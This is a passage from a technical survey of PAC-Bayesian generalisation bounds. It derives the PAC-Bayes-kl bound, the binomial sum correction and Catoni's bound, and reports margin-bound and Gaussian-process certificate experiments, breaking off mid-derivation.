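John Langford and Matthias Seeger put the binary kl into the theorem in a technical report of January 2001, when McAllester's 2003 paper was already circulating. *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, a conference paper by Langford, Seeger and Megiddo from the same year, still used the square-root form and referred readers to the report for tighter versions. In March 2002 Seeger published a much shorter proof and thanked the physicist Manfred Opper for comments that had simplified it. The journal version, *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*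 (Seeger, 2002), attributes the simplification to convex duality, the relation behind the change-of-measure inequality. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) tightened the one constant that was still loose.

The result is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Fix a prior P. With probability at least 1-δ over the draw of the m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q||true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ))/m,

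where ξ(m) is the binomial sum

ξ(m) = the sum over k from 0 to m of C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1-k/m)^(m-k),

with 0^0 counted as 1. The 2001 and 2002 versions have m+1 in place of ξ(m), and Maurer's has 2√m. Both are upper limits on the same sum.

### The proof

The proof follows the same plan as McAllester's, but the exponential now contains the binary kl, and one can calculate the exponential's mean exactly.

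1. Take one classifier c with true error p, strictly between 0 and 1, and let K be its number of training errors. Define Y(c) = exp(m × kl(K/m||p)), which is large when the training error is misleading. The mean of Y(c) over samples is a sum over the m+1 values that K can take. The probability of k errors is C(m,k) p^k (1-p)^(m-k), and writing out the exponential for k errors gives

   exp(m × kl(k/m||p)) = ((k/m)/p)^k × ((1-k/m)/(1-p))^(m-k).

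In the product of the two, p^k and (1-p)^(m-k) cancel, leaving C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1-k/m)^(m-k), which sums over k to ξ(m). The mean is therefore ξ(m) for every classifier whose true error p is strictly between 0 and 1. If p is 0 or 1, K/m always equals p, so Y(c) is always 1, which is less than ξ(m).

2. Let M be the average of Y(c) under the prior. As in McAllester's proof, the two averages can change places, so the mean of M over samples is at most ξ(m).

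3. By Markov's inequality, M ≤ ξ(m)/δ with probability at least 1-δ. In the running example ξ(1,000) is 40.3, so M is at most 806 on at least 95% of samples.

4. On any sample where M ≤ ξ(m)/δ, the change-of-measure inequality with h(c) = m × kl(training error of c||true error of c) gives, for every Q at once,

   m × (average of kl(training error of c||true error of c) under Q) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ).

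5. The left side averages the kl over classifiers, but the theorem needs the kl between the two averages. The binary kl is convex in its two arguments jointly, so by Jensen's inequality the kl between the averages is the smaller of the two. This gives the theorem.

6. Kl inversion turns the right-hand side into a certificate.

The cancellation in the first step can be checked for a classifier that makes exactly 50 errors on 1,000 examples. If its true error is 6%, this count has probability 2.3% and Y(c) is 2.55. If its true error is 10%, the probability is only 3.2 in a billion, but Y(c) is about 18 million. The product is 0.058 in both cases. It is the same for every p because, for a given count, Y(c) is inversely proportional to the probability of that count.

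In the running example, the right-hand side of the fourth step is ln 100 + ln 806 = 11.30. Dividing by 1,000 gives a budget of 0.0113, and kl inversion at a training error of 5% gives a certificate of 8.96%.

The Jensen step is loose only if the classifiers in the posterior differ in training error or true error. Suppose Q puts half its probability on a classifier with training error 2% and true error 4%, and half on one where both are 8%. The average of the two kl values is 0.0032, while the kl between the average training error, 5%, and the average true error, 6%, is 0.0009.

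The same inequality also bounds the true error from below, because the binary kl grows as the true error moves away from the empirical error in either direction. Here the randomized classifier's true error lies between 2.4% and 9.0%, with a single 5% failure probability covering both bounds. Langford's 2005 version sets the kl to zero when the true error is below the empirical error, so it gives only the upper bound.

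### How large the binomial sum is

Dekel and Dvijotham (2011) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis* that every term of ξ(m) is itself a probability. If a coin lands heads with probability k/m, the term for k is the chance of getting exactly k heads in m flips. No term exceeds 1, and there are m+1 terms, so ξ(m) ≤ m+1. Seeger reached the same bound through the entropy of a coin flip.

Replacing every term with 1 greatly overestimates the sum. The first and last terms equal 1, because a coin that never or always shows heads has a certain outcome, but the terms between them are smaller. A coin with bias 0.05 shows exactly 50 heads in 1,000 flips with probability 0.058, and a fair coin shows exactly 500 with probability 0.025. For m = 4, the five terms are 1, 0.42, 0.375, 0.42 and 1, which sum to 3.22, compared with the estimate of 5.

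Maurer's improvement comes from Stirling's formula, by which k! lies between √(2πk)(k/e)^k and the same expression times e^(1/(12k)). Set the two end terms aside. The other terms have the form

(m!/m^m) × (k^k/k!) × ((m-k)^(m-k)/(m-k)!).

Stirling's formula turns the three factors into, at most, e^(1/(12m)) √(2πm) e^(-m), then e^k/√(2πk), then e^(m-k)/√(2π(m-k)). The powers of e cancel, apart from the small correction, and the sum becomes

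e^(1/(12m)) √(m/(2π)) × (the sum over k from 1 to m-1 of 1/√(k(m-k))).

The last sum approximates the area under the curve 1/√(t(1-t)) between 0 and 1. That area is π, and the sum never exceeds it. Adding back the two end terms gives

ξ(m) ≤ e^(1/(12m)) √(πm/2) + 2.

This is at most 2√m for m ≥ 8, and Seldin confirms by direct calculation that ξ(m) ≤ 2√m also holds for m from 1 to 7.

One can get closer still. An algebraic identity turns the sum into

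ξ(m) = (m!/m^m) × (the sum over k from 0 to m of m^k/k!).

Multiplied by e^(-m), the sum on the right is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean m (the usual model for counts of rare events) is at most m. For large m this probability is about 1/2 + 2/(3√(2πm)), an approximation that goes back to Ramanujan. The remaining factor, m! e^m/m^m, is about √(2πm) by Stirling's formula. Multiplying the two gives

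ξ(m) ≈ √(πm/2) + 2/3.

At m = 1,000 the approximation is 40.300 and the exact value is 40.303. Even at m = 4, the approximation is 3.17 and the exact value is 3.22.

Dekel and Dvijotham's lecture notes give √m as a lower bound on the sum and √(2m) as an upper bound. The upper bound holds only for m ≥ 19, so a certificate for a smaller sample should not rely on it. At m = 1, for instance, the sum is 2 and √(2m) is 1.41.

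### What each version gives

The table shows the certificate for the running example, which has 5% training error, KL(Q||P) = ln 100 = 4.61, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The last row shows the formula's value without any correction, although the proof does not justify omitting it.

| Value used for the sum | At m = 1,000 | Its logarithm | Budget for the binary kl | Upper bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
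| m+1 | 1,001 | 6.91 | 0.0145 | 9.60% |
| 2√m | 63.2 | 4.15 | 0.0117 | 9.06% |
| Exact ξ(m) | 40.3 | 3.70 | 0.0113 | 8.96% |
| 1 (no correction) | 1 | 0 | 0.0076 | 8.15% |

Replacing 2√m with the exact sum lowers the bound by only 0.1 percentage points. The ratio of 2√m to the sum rises toward about 1.6 as m grows, so the numerator shrinks by at most ln 1.6, or about 0.47. Most papers therefore quote 2√m, which needs no computation. The exact sum is easy to compute, though, so a certificate may as well use it.

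The version that Maurer improved had ln(2m) in the numerator and m-1 in the denominator, and gives 9.73% here. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular, but significant" when expressed as a change in failure probability. With 10,000 examples, a certificate that held with failure probability δ = 1/100 now holds with δ below 1/10,000, because the quantity inside the logarithm is smaller by a factor of √m and δ can shrink by the same factor.

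Using the exact sum but keeping the square root would lower McAllester's 14.1% to 12.5%, and kl inversion accounts for the remaining 3.6 points of improvement. Inversion helps more when the training error is lower. If the 10,000 good candidates made no training errors, the binary kl would reduce to -ln(1-p) and the certificate would be 1.1%, compared with 7.5% for the square-root form with the same numerator.

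The theorem now also improves on the union bound in the running example, 8.96% against 10.0%. If Q is uniform over N of the million candidates, KL(Q||P) is ln(1,000,000/N). The sum KL(Q||P) + ln ξ(m) is then less than the union bound's ln(1,000,000) exactly when N exceeds ξ(m), so 41 equally good candidates are enough. It took about 7,500 when both bounds had the square-root form, and it would take 1,002 with m+1 in place of the exact sum ξ(m).

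For a posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier, the union bound is still better. Both bounds then have a penalty of ln(1,000,000), but the PAC-Bayes-kl bound adds ln ξ(m), which raises the certificate from 10.0% to 10.7%. Langford finds it "somewhat surprising" that covering every distribution Q adds only this one small term, which is ln(m+1)/m in the 2005 version.

### Losses between 0 and 1

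The first step of the proof used the binomial distribution, which applies when each prediction is either right or wrong. Many losses also take values in between. For example, a program that marks essays might incur a loss of 0.3 for a mark that is slightly off and 1 for a mark that is completely wrong. Maurer showed that the same theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, with average loss in place of error rate.

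The argument replaces each graded loss with a coin flip. If a classifier's losses on the m examples are x_1 to x_m, the i-th coin shows 1 with probability x_i and 0 otherwise. Given the losses, the expected average of the coins is the average loss. The function exp(m × kl(average||μ)), where μ is the expected loss, is convex in the average, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average loss is at most its mean over the coin flips. When the examples are also random, each coin shows 1 with probability μ, independently of the others, so the number of ones follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability μ. For the coins, the exponential therefore has mean ξ(m), or 1 if μ is 0 or 1, and its mean for the graded losses is no larger.

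The result is valid but can be loose, because a coin flip varies more than any other loss between 0 and 1 with the same mean. Seldin gives the extreme case of a loss that equals 1/2 on every example. The average loss is always 1/2, but the theorem gives the same certificate as it would for fair coin flips with that average. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of zero, the certificate is 55.8%.

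### A price for counts, not for posteriors

The factor m+1 looks like the result of a union bound over the m+1 possible error counts. For a single classifier, a union bound over counts does give the same formula. Split δ evenly among the counts, and call a count "surprising" if its probability is below δ/(m+1). The probability of getting any surprising count is less than δ. Every other count k has probability at least δ/(m+1). By the Chernoff bound, its probability is also at most exp(-m × kl(k/m||p)). Together these give

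kl(k/m||p) ≤ ln((m+1)/δ)/m.

Langford's 2005 proof shows the connection by replacing the exponential of the kl with 1 divided by the probability of the observed count. The mean of this quantity is m+1, because each of the m+1 possible counts contributes its probability times the reciprocal, which is 1. The proof then proceeds as above and uses the Chernoff bound at the end to convert the probability into a binary kl.

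Each term of ξ(m) is the ratio between the true probability of a count and its Chernoff estimate, exp(-m × kl(k/m||p)). This ratio is less than 1 for most counts. At 50 errors in 1,000 it is 0.058, so the Chernoff estimate is about 17 times too high. Adding up the actual ratios, instead of counting each as 1, reduces the total from 1,001 to 40.3.

The Occam's Razor bound divides δ among the classifiers, while the PAC-Bayes proof assigns all of δ to one event, M > ξ(m)/δ. When that event does not occur, the inequality holds for every posterior, so the proof does not need to add up failure probabilities over posteriors.

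The bound for a single classifier fixed in advance does not need the correction for counts. For 50 errors in 1,000, the Chernoff form of the test-set bound gave 6.9% with no correction beyond ln(1/δ), while applying Markov's inequality to Y(c) gives 7.9%. The Chernoff form is tighter because a higher true error always makes low counts less likely, so one tail probability covers all the misleading counts.

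Seldin notes that this shortcut does not work in the PAC-Bayes proof. It shows that Y(c), counting only errors on the low side, exceeds any level x with probability at most 1/x. But M is an average of Y over many classifiers, and an average of variables that each satisfy this bound need not satisfy it. The mean of M, however, is the average of the means of Y(c). The proof therefore has to use the mean of Y(c), which is ξ(m).

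### Why this proof cannot drop the term

Maurer asked whether the logarithm of the sample size was needed at all, and answered the question for this line of proof. The first part of the answer is a lower bound on the sum, ξ(m) ≥ √m, which also follows from Stirling's formula. Seldin derives it for m ≥ 88 and checks the smaller values one by one. Better estimates of the binomial terms therefore cannot remove the growth with √m.

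The second part shows that the other steps of the proof cannot make up for it. On each sample, consider the quantity

exp(m × (average of kl(training error of c||true error of c) under Q) - KL(Q||P)).

Up to the Jensen step, the proof in effect shows that the mean of this quantity over samples is at most ξ(m) for any rule that picks Q from the sample, and then applies Markov's inequality. Maurer chose the rule that maximizes the quantity, Q(c) = P(c)Y(c)/M. With this posterior, the change-of-measure inequality is an equality, so the quantity equals M on every sample. If every classifier's true error is strictly between 0 and 1, the mean of M is exactly ξ(m), so no smaller constant can bound the mean for every rule.

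A learner cannot compute this posterior, because Y(c) depends on the unknown true errors. The bound must still hold for it, because the theorem covers every posterior, including those chosen using the true errors.

Maurer concludes that removing the term, if possible, "would have to follow a completely different path". The argument does not rule out a bound without the term, because it concerns a mean, and a few rare samples with enormous values can make a mean large. Maurer calls Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof, and the argument does not determine how often the bound fails. It also does not cover the Jensen step, which adds some slack when the posterior is spread over dissimilar classifiers. Bounds by Catoni and by Audibert and Bousquet had already reduced or removed the logarithm, but they multiply KL(Q||P) by a constant greater than 1, so they are weaker than Maurer's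 whenever the KL divergence grows faster than ln m, which Maurer considers the usual case in machine learning.

### When the correction matters

The correction adds ln ξ(m)/m to the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality, and this term falls almost as fast as 1/m. The table varies only the number of examples, with the training error fixed at 5%, the KL divergence at 4.61 and δ at 0.05.

| m | ξ(m) | ln ξ(m)/m | Bound without the term | Bound with the term |
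|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.55 | 0.067 | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 40.3 | 0.0037 | 8.15% | 8.96% |
| 60,000 | 307.7 | 0.000095 | 5.35% | 5.47% |

With 30 examples, the term adds five percentage points to the bound. Using 2√m would give 40.0%, and m+1 would give 42.4%. A researcher with only a few dozen labelled cases, as in some medical studies, has good reason to compute the sum exactly and to look for a proof that doesn't need it.

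With 60,000 examples, the correction term loosens the bound by about 0.1 points when the KL divergence is very small. A KL divergence of 5,000 would add 0.083 to the budget, nearly 900 times as much as the correction.

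## 2002 to 2009: first useful certificates, for linear classifiers and support vector machines

The running example listed its candidates one by one, which made the KL divergence easy to calculate. With real-valued weights, the prior and posterior must be simple enough that both the KL divergence and the randomized classifier's training error have formulas. In 2002, Langford and Shawe-Taylor found such a pair for linear classifiers in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*. The simpler version from Langford's 2005 tutorial comes first here.

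### A Gaussian moved along the learned direction

A linear classifier with weight vector w labels an input x as +1 or -1 according to the sign of w·x. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change this sign, so the predictions depend only on the direction of w.

The prior P draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction, so it favours no classifier over another. The posterior Q is the same distribution with its mean moved a distance μ in the direction of w.

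To find the KL divergence, rotate the coordinates until the first axis points along w. In all the other directions the posterior equals the prior and contributes nothing. Along the first axis, the posterior is normal with mean μ and the prior is normal with mean 0, both with variance 1. At a point t, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

t²/2 - (t-μ)²/2 = μt - μ²/2.

The mean of t under the posterior is μ, so

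KL(Q||P) = μ² - μ²/2 = μ²/2.

The training error depends on how clearly w classifies each example. The normalized margin of an example (x, y) is

γ = y(w·x)/(|w||x|),

where |·| is the length of a vector. It is the cosine of the angle between w and x, with the sign reversed if y = -1. It lies between -1 and 1, and it is positive exactly when w classifies the example correctly.

For each prediction, the randomized classifier draws the weight vector μw/|w| + g, where g consists of independent standard normal numbers. Its dot product with yx/|x| has two parts. The first is μγ. The second is a single standard normal number, because the projection of g onto any direction is standard normal. The draw errs when this noise is below -μγ, which has probability F̄(μγ), where F̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds z. Therefore

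training error of Q = the average over the m examples of F̄(μγ).

This is a softened count of errors, in which an example with γ = 0 counts as half an error. As μ grows, correctly classified examples count for almost nothing and misclassified ones count as almost a full error, so the average approaches the training error of w itself.

Putting both formulas into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives the margin bound. With probability at least 1-δ, for every direction w and every μ > 0,

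kl(average of F̄(μγ)||true error of Q) ≤ (μ²/2 + ln(2√m/δ))/m.

Langford's version has m+1 in place of 2√m.

The number of features does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 features, the noise vector g has a length of about 100, so at μ = 9 a typical draw points about 85 degrees away from w. Such a draw can still classify well, because only the component of the noise along x affects the prediction for x, and that component has a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the number of features.

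### Choosing μ

Suppose m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and every training example has a margin of 0.3. Then ln(2√m/δ) = 7.14. At μ = 5, the KL divergence is 12.5 and the training error is F̄(1.5) = 6.7%. The right-hand side of the bound is (12.5 + 7.14)/1000 = 0.0196, and inverting the kl gives a certificate of 12.8%.

| μ | KL(Q\|\|P) | Training error of Q | Budget for the binary kl | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
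| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.0071 | 56.0% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.7% | 0.0196 | 12.8% |
| 7 | 24.5 | 1.8% | 0.0316 | 7.3% |
| 9 | 40.5 | 0.35% | 0.0476 | 5.9% |
| 12 | 72 | 0.016% | 0.0791 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 200 | about 0 | 0.2071 | 18.7% |

Raising μ lowers the training error but increases the KL divergence. Between μ = 5 and μ = 9, the training error falls by 6.3 percentage points, which outweighs the 0.028 increase in the budget. Beyond 9, the training error can fall by only another third of a percentage point, while the KL divergence keeps growing with the square of μ, so the best value is very close to 9.

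Smaller margins need a larger μ to overcome the noise. If every margin were 0.1, the best μ would be about 18 and the certificate 24.7%. Misclassified examples lower the best μ. If 50 of the 1,000 examples had a margin of -0.3 and the rest 0.3, the best μ would be about 7.7 and the certificate 14.5%.

Each combination of a direction and a μ defines one posterior, so the learner can compute this whole table on the training data and keep the lowest certificate without further correction. Langford's procedure searches for the best μ between 1 and 100. The bound can have more than one minimum in μ, but Langford found only one for support vector machines on reasonable data sets. The prior's variance does not need tuning, because rescaling the prior and the posterior together leaves the bound unchanged.

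### The 2002 version and older margin bounds

Langford and Shawe-Taylor originally used a truncated Gaussian posterior rather than a shifted one. They kept the prior in every direction perpendicular to w and, along w, cut off everything below μ. This is the prior restricted to a subset of probability F̄(μ), so the KL divergence is ln(1/F̄(μ)). At μ = 9 it is 43.6, compared with 40.5 for the shifted Gaussian. Their formula for the training error assumes that a larger component along w never makes an example more likely to be misclassified, which is true only for examples that w classifies correctly. The shifted Gaussian's formula is exact whether or not w classifies the example correctly.

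The 2002 paper also gives a rule of thumb. If every example has a margin of at least γ, then μ = 3/γ makes the training error negligible, and for large m the certificate is roughly 9/(2γ²m). With a margin of 0.25, the bound drops below 1 at around 100 examples and below 0.5 at around 200. Langford and Shawe-Taylor suggest a constant of 9 or 18. Comparable earlier margin bounds had constants of 1,000 or left them unstated, and they needed more examples by a factor of log(m)². Seeger reports that the margin bound then commonly cited in support of support vector machines gave no guarantee below 34,816 examples. *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* later replaced the search over μ with an explicit formula, which allowed a direct comparison with the older bounds and showed that the PAC-Bayesian ones were significantly tighter.

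### Langford's experiment with support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to give its examples large margins, with a constant C that sets the price of falling short. It often works on a very large set of features derived from the original ones, without ever listing them. A kernel function k(x, x') returns the dot product of the two derived feature vectors, and the learned w is a weighted sum of the training examples, with weights α_i. The normalized margin then needs only kernel values:

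γ = y Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) / √(k(x, x) Σ_i,j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)).

A popular choice, the Gaussian kernel, corresponds to infinitely many derived features. A bound that grew with their number would be useless here.

Langford tested the margin bound on eight two-class problems with real-valued features from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. Each problem had between 145 and 1,428 examples. Langford trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on 70% of each data set, then compared the margin bound at its best μ, computed on that 70%, with the binomial test-set bound, computed on the other 30%. Each bound had a failure probability of 0.01.

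The margin bounds were tight enough to be informative, and Langford contrasts them with a tradition of margin bounds that had no practical use. The new bounds were still looser than the test-set bounds. Langford pointed out that this comparison was unfair to the margin bounds, because a learner with a good training-set bound would not hold out any data. When computed on all the data, the margin bounds improved somewhat but were still not competitive with the test-set bounds.

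In the margin-0.3 example, the best certificate is 7.9% on 700 of the 1,000 examples and 5.9% on all 1,000. If the classifier trained on 700 made no errors on the other 300, the test-set bound would be 1.0%. The margin bound is larger because it includes a penalty for the 40.5 units of KL divergence, in addition to the penalty for δ that both bounds include.

The two limits also apply to different predictors. The margin bound applies to the randomized classifier, and extending it to the SVM itself requires an additional argument or a factor of 2. Langford thought the margin bound might still be useful for very small samples, in combination with a test set, or for choosing settings such as C.

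### Seeger's Gaussian-process classifiers

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. A classifier predicts the sign of such a function. Given the labels, Bayes' rule produces a posterior that is not Gaussian and is too complicated to compute, so practical methods approximate it with a Gaussian. Seeger observed that this approximation also makes the PAC-Bayes theorem easy to apply.

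The prior P is the Gaussian process fixed in advance, and the posterior Q is the approximate one. Once the function's values at the m training inputs are known, both distributions describe the rest of the function identically. The KL divergence between the two processes is therefore the one between two m-dimensional normal distributions:

KL(Q||P) = ½ (ln(det K/det Σ) + trace(K⁻¹Σ) + aᵀK⁻¹a - m).

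Here K and Σ are the prior and posterior covariance matrices at the training inputs, and a is the vector of posterior means. The probability of misclassifying an example again has the form F̄(y × posterior mean/posterior standard deviation).

Seeger applied this to telling handwritten twos from threes in the MNIST digit images, with δ = 0.01. Each run used a fresh training sample from a pool of 12,089 images and a test set of 1,000 other images. Seeger chose the kernel's settings on separate examples to keep the prior independent of the data used for the certificate. The table shows averages over ten runs for two approximations. The Laplace method centres a Gaussian on the posterior's highest point, and the sparse method builds its classifier from a tenth of the training examples.

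| Method | Training examples | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 3.6% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Sparse | 5,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| Sparse | 9,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The KL divergence, calculated from the Laplace figures, was about 39 with 500 examples and about 250 with 9,000. It grew about sixfold while the sample grew eighteenfold, so the penalty per example shrank.

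For comparison, Seeger computed a compression bound, which applies when a learner can rebuild its classifier from a small subset of the training examples, so that the remaining examples act almost like a test set. For the non-randomized version of the sparse method, this bound was about 30% at both sample sizes. For SVMs it was 25% with 5,000 examples and 21% with 9,000, and Seeger found no better SVM bound for this task. An older PAC-Bayesian bound that depends only on the smallest margin was about 16, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

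The SVMs had poorer guarantees but were more accurate. Their test errors were 0.5% and 0.4%, compared with 0.8% and 0.4% for the sparse Gaussian process when it predicted with the posterior mean instead of a random draw. Seeger called this reversal a dilemma that researchers needed to resolve or at least understand better.

Seeger also tested whether the certificate could help choose a kernel setting. On six samples of 5,000 examples, the certificate and the test error rose and fell together as the setting varied. But Seeger advised against relying on the certificate for this choice, because it was more than three times the test error, and the gap between them was ten times larger than the variation of either. Seeger preferred to use such bounds as a "safety net" alongside a more accurate method such as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

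### Training by minimizing the bound

Langford warned that choosing the posterior with the lowest certificate improves the guarantee but does not necessarily reduce the true error. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues tried this way of choosing the posterior on a large scale in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (2009).

They used the shifted Gaussian, with the length of w in the role of μ. They started from Catoni's bound, which is linear in the training error and has a constant C to be fixed in advance. Minimizing it over w means minimizing

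C Σ_i F̄(y_i w·x_i/|x_i|) + |w|²/2.

The SVM minimizes

C Σ_i max(0, 1 - y_i w·x_i) + |w|²/2.

The SVM and PAC-Bayes objectives have the same second term. SVM practitioners call it a regularizer, and in the PAC-Bayes bound it is the KL divergence from the prior. The first terms differ in how they treat bad mistakes. For an example with |x| = 1 and y w·x = -5, the Gaussian tail gives a loss of about 1, while the SVM's loss is 6 and keeps growing for worse mistakes. The SVM's loss is convex, so its training problem has no suboptimal local minima. The PAC-Bayes objective can have several, and Germain and colleagues ran up to 100 descents from random starting points for each value of C. In a companion paper, *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization*, Germain, Lacasse and colleagues showed that replacing the error count with a convex upper bound makes the PAC-Bayes objective convex.

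The PAC-Bayes-kl bound needs no C. Differentiating it shows that, at its minimum, w also solves the problem above, with

C = ln(B(1-R)/(R(1-B))),

where R is the randomized classifier's training error and B is the certificate. In the margin-0.3 example, this C is about 2.9. Germain and colleagues minimized this bound by gradient descent on 19 data sets with 104 to 4,062 training examples and compared the result with an SVM, both with a Gaussian kernel. The certificates below hold with δ = 0.05 for the randomized classifier, and the test errors are those of the linear classifier at its centre. For the SVM, they chose the length of w that gave the lowest certificate.

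| Data set | Training examples | SVM: test error | SVM: certificate | Bound minimizer: test error | Bound minimizer: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 104 | 16.3% | 59.9% | 25.0% | 56.0% |
| Breast cancer | 343 | 3.8% | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 479 | 8.1% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 500 | 1.1% | 21.6% | 1.4% | 16.1% |
| Adult | 1,809 | 15.9% | 53.5% | 17.3% | 27.4% |
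| Mushroom | 4,062 | 0.0% | 21.3% | 0.7% | 11.9% |

The bound minimizer had the lower certificate on all 19 data sets, but its test error was higher than the SVM's on 14 of them and lower on only three. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The most important exception was tic-tac-toe, where the bound minimizer made more than four times as many errors as the SVM. With 479 examples, the KL divergence needed to fit that problem would have raised the bound more than the reduction in errors would have lowered it, so the minimizer stayed close to the prior.

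Results from a second algorithm confirm that the KL divergence penalty was the problem. This algorithm minimized the first objective above but chose C by cross-validation instead of by the bound. Its test error on tic-tac-toe was 7.7%, about as good as the SVM's, but its certificate was a vacuous 54.8%. Across the 19 data sets it was competitive with the SVM.

Germain and colleagues got much lower certificates from a third algorithm, which used half of the training data to choose where to centre the prior. The KL divergence is then half the squared distance between the centres of the prior and the posterior. The certificate fell to 5.2% on the MNIST task and 1.1% on Mushroom, although the test error on tic-tac-toe was still 17.3%.

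Germain and colleagues ran the bound minimizer with 15 different widths for the Gaussian kernel and kept the width that gave the lowest certificate. Unlike μ, the width is part of the prior. The theorem does not cover a choice among priors, so they computed each certificate with δ/15 in place of δ, which adds ln 15 ≈ 2.7 to the numerator.

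## 2007 to 2024: explicit union bounds for settings tuned on the data

A learner can tune the posterior on the data without a union-bound correction, but choosing among priors requires one, such as the ln 15 that Germain and colleagues added for their 15 kernel widths. Some bounds also contain a free parameter that, like the prior, the learner must fix before seeing the data.

The remedy is the weighted union bound behind the Occam's Razor bound, applied to settings instead of classifiers. Before seeing the data, the learner lists the possible settings, finitely or countably many, and gives setting j a weight w_j, with the weights summing to at most 1. The learner then applies the theorem to each setting with failure probability δw_j, so with probability at least 1-δ every posterior Q and every prior P_j on the list satisfy

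kl(training error of Q||true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q||P_j) + ln(1/w_j) + ln(ξ(m)/δ))/m.

The learner may now pick j by any method, but this adds ln(1/w_j) nats (units of the natural logarithm) to the bound's complexity term. In the running example, each extra nat raises the 8.96% certificate by about 0.2 percentage points.

When the settings are priors, mixing them into a single prior P = Σ w_j P_j adds the same penalty as a union bound. The mixture gives every classifier at least w_j times the probability that P_j gives it, so KL(Q||P) is at most KL(Q||P_j) + ln(1/w_j). Alquier does this for several models that have no classifiers in common, where the penalty is exactly ln(1/w_j). The mixture also covers posteriors spread over several models.

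Certificates based on description length count the penalty for tuned settings in bits. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, the code for a model must record which of K configurations produced it. This takes log2 K bits, rounded up. For 100 configurations that is 7 bits, or 4.9 nats, slightly more than ln 100 = 4.6.

### Catoni's bound

The best-known bound with a free parameter comes from Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*. Fix a prior P and a number β > 0. With probability at least 1-δ, every posterior Q satisfies

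true error of Q ≤ (1 - exp(-β × training error of Q - (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m))/(1 - e^(-β)).

The formula contains no binomial sum. To see why, replace the binary kl in the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with the function

G_β(q, p) = -βq - ln(1 - p + p e^(-β)).

For a classifier with true error p that makes K errors on the m examples, the exponential in the proof becomes

exp(m × G_β(K/m, p)) = e^(-βK)/(1 - p + p e^(-β))^m.

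The derivation of the Chernoff bound showed that the denominator, (1 - p + p e^(-β))^m, is the mean of e^(-βK) over samples. The exponential therefore has mean exactly 1 for every classifier, whereas the version with the binary kl had mean ξ(m). The rest of the proof is unchanged, because G_β is convex too. Solving G_β(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m for p gives the bound.

Catoni's earlier versions approximated the mean of e^(-βK), and he found that using the exact value made the results simpler and tighter. The bound requires only that the examples be independent. If they come from different distributions, it still holds for the error rate averaged over those distributions.

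For a fixed β, the posterior with the lowest bound is the Gibbs posterior, which divides a classifier's weight by e^β for each training error. (The β of the Gibbs posterior in McAllester's theorem corresponds to mβ here.)

In the running example, KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) = 4.61 + 3.00 = 7.60, and the certificate depends on β as follows.

| β fixed in advance | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.2% |
| 0.25 | 9.0% |
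| 0.52 | 8.15% |
| 1 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 11.8% |

Any β between about 0.26 and 1.04 gives a tighter bound than the 8.96% from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, so a learner with a rough idea of the outcome can get a tighter bound by fixing β in advance. The best value, 0.52, depends on the training error and the KL divergence, which the learner knows only after seeing the data.

If a learner expects no training errors, the natural choice is to let β grow without limit. The bound then becomes 1 - exp(-(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m) for posteriors with zero training error, and 1 for all others. If the 10,000 good candidates had made no training errors, this bound would be 0.76%, compared with 1.1% for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

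### A theorem for any comparison function

The two proofs differ only in the function that compares the training error with the true error. Germain and colleagues turned this into a general theorem in 2009, and Bégin and colleagues later removed a technical condition. Take any convex function Δ(q, p), fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1-δ, every posterior Q satisfies

Δ(training error of Q, true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(I(m)/δ))/m,

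where I(m) is the largest value, over all r between 0 and 1, of

the sum over k from 0 to m of C(m,k) r^k (1-r)^(m-k) e^(mΔ(k/m, r)).

The sum is the mean of the exponential for a classifier with true error r. The maximum over r is there because nobody knows the true errors of the classifiers in the prior.

With the binary kl as Δ, the sum is ξ(m) for every r strictly between 0 and 1. With G_β it is 1. With Δ = 2(q-p)², it is at most ξ(m), because Pinsker's inequality makes this function smaller than the binary kl, and the result is the square-root bound. The theorem thus reduces the search for new bounds of this type to a search for good comparison functions. For a single fixed data set and posterior, none of them beats the best Catoni bound, as Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) proved in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*

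### What choosing β afterwards costs

Suppose the learner ignores the rule and picks the β with the lowest bound after seeing the data. For given q < p, setting the derivative of G_β(q, p) with respect to β to zero gives

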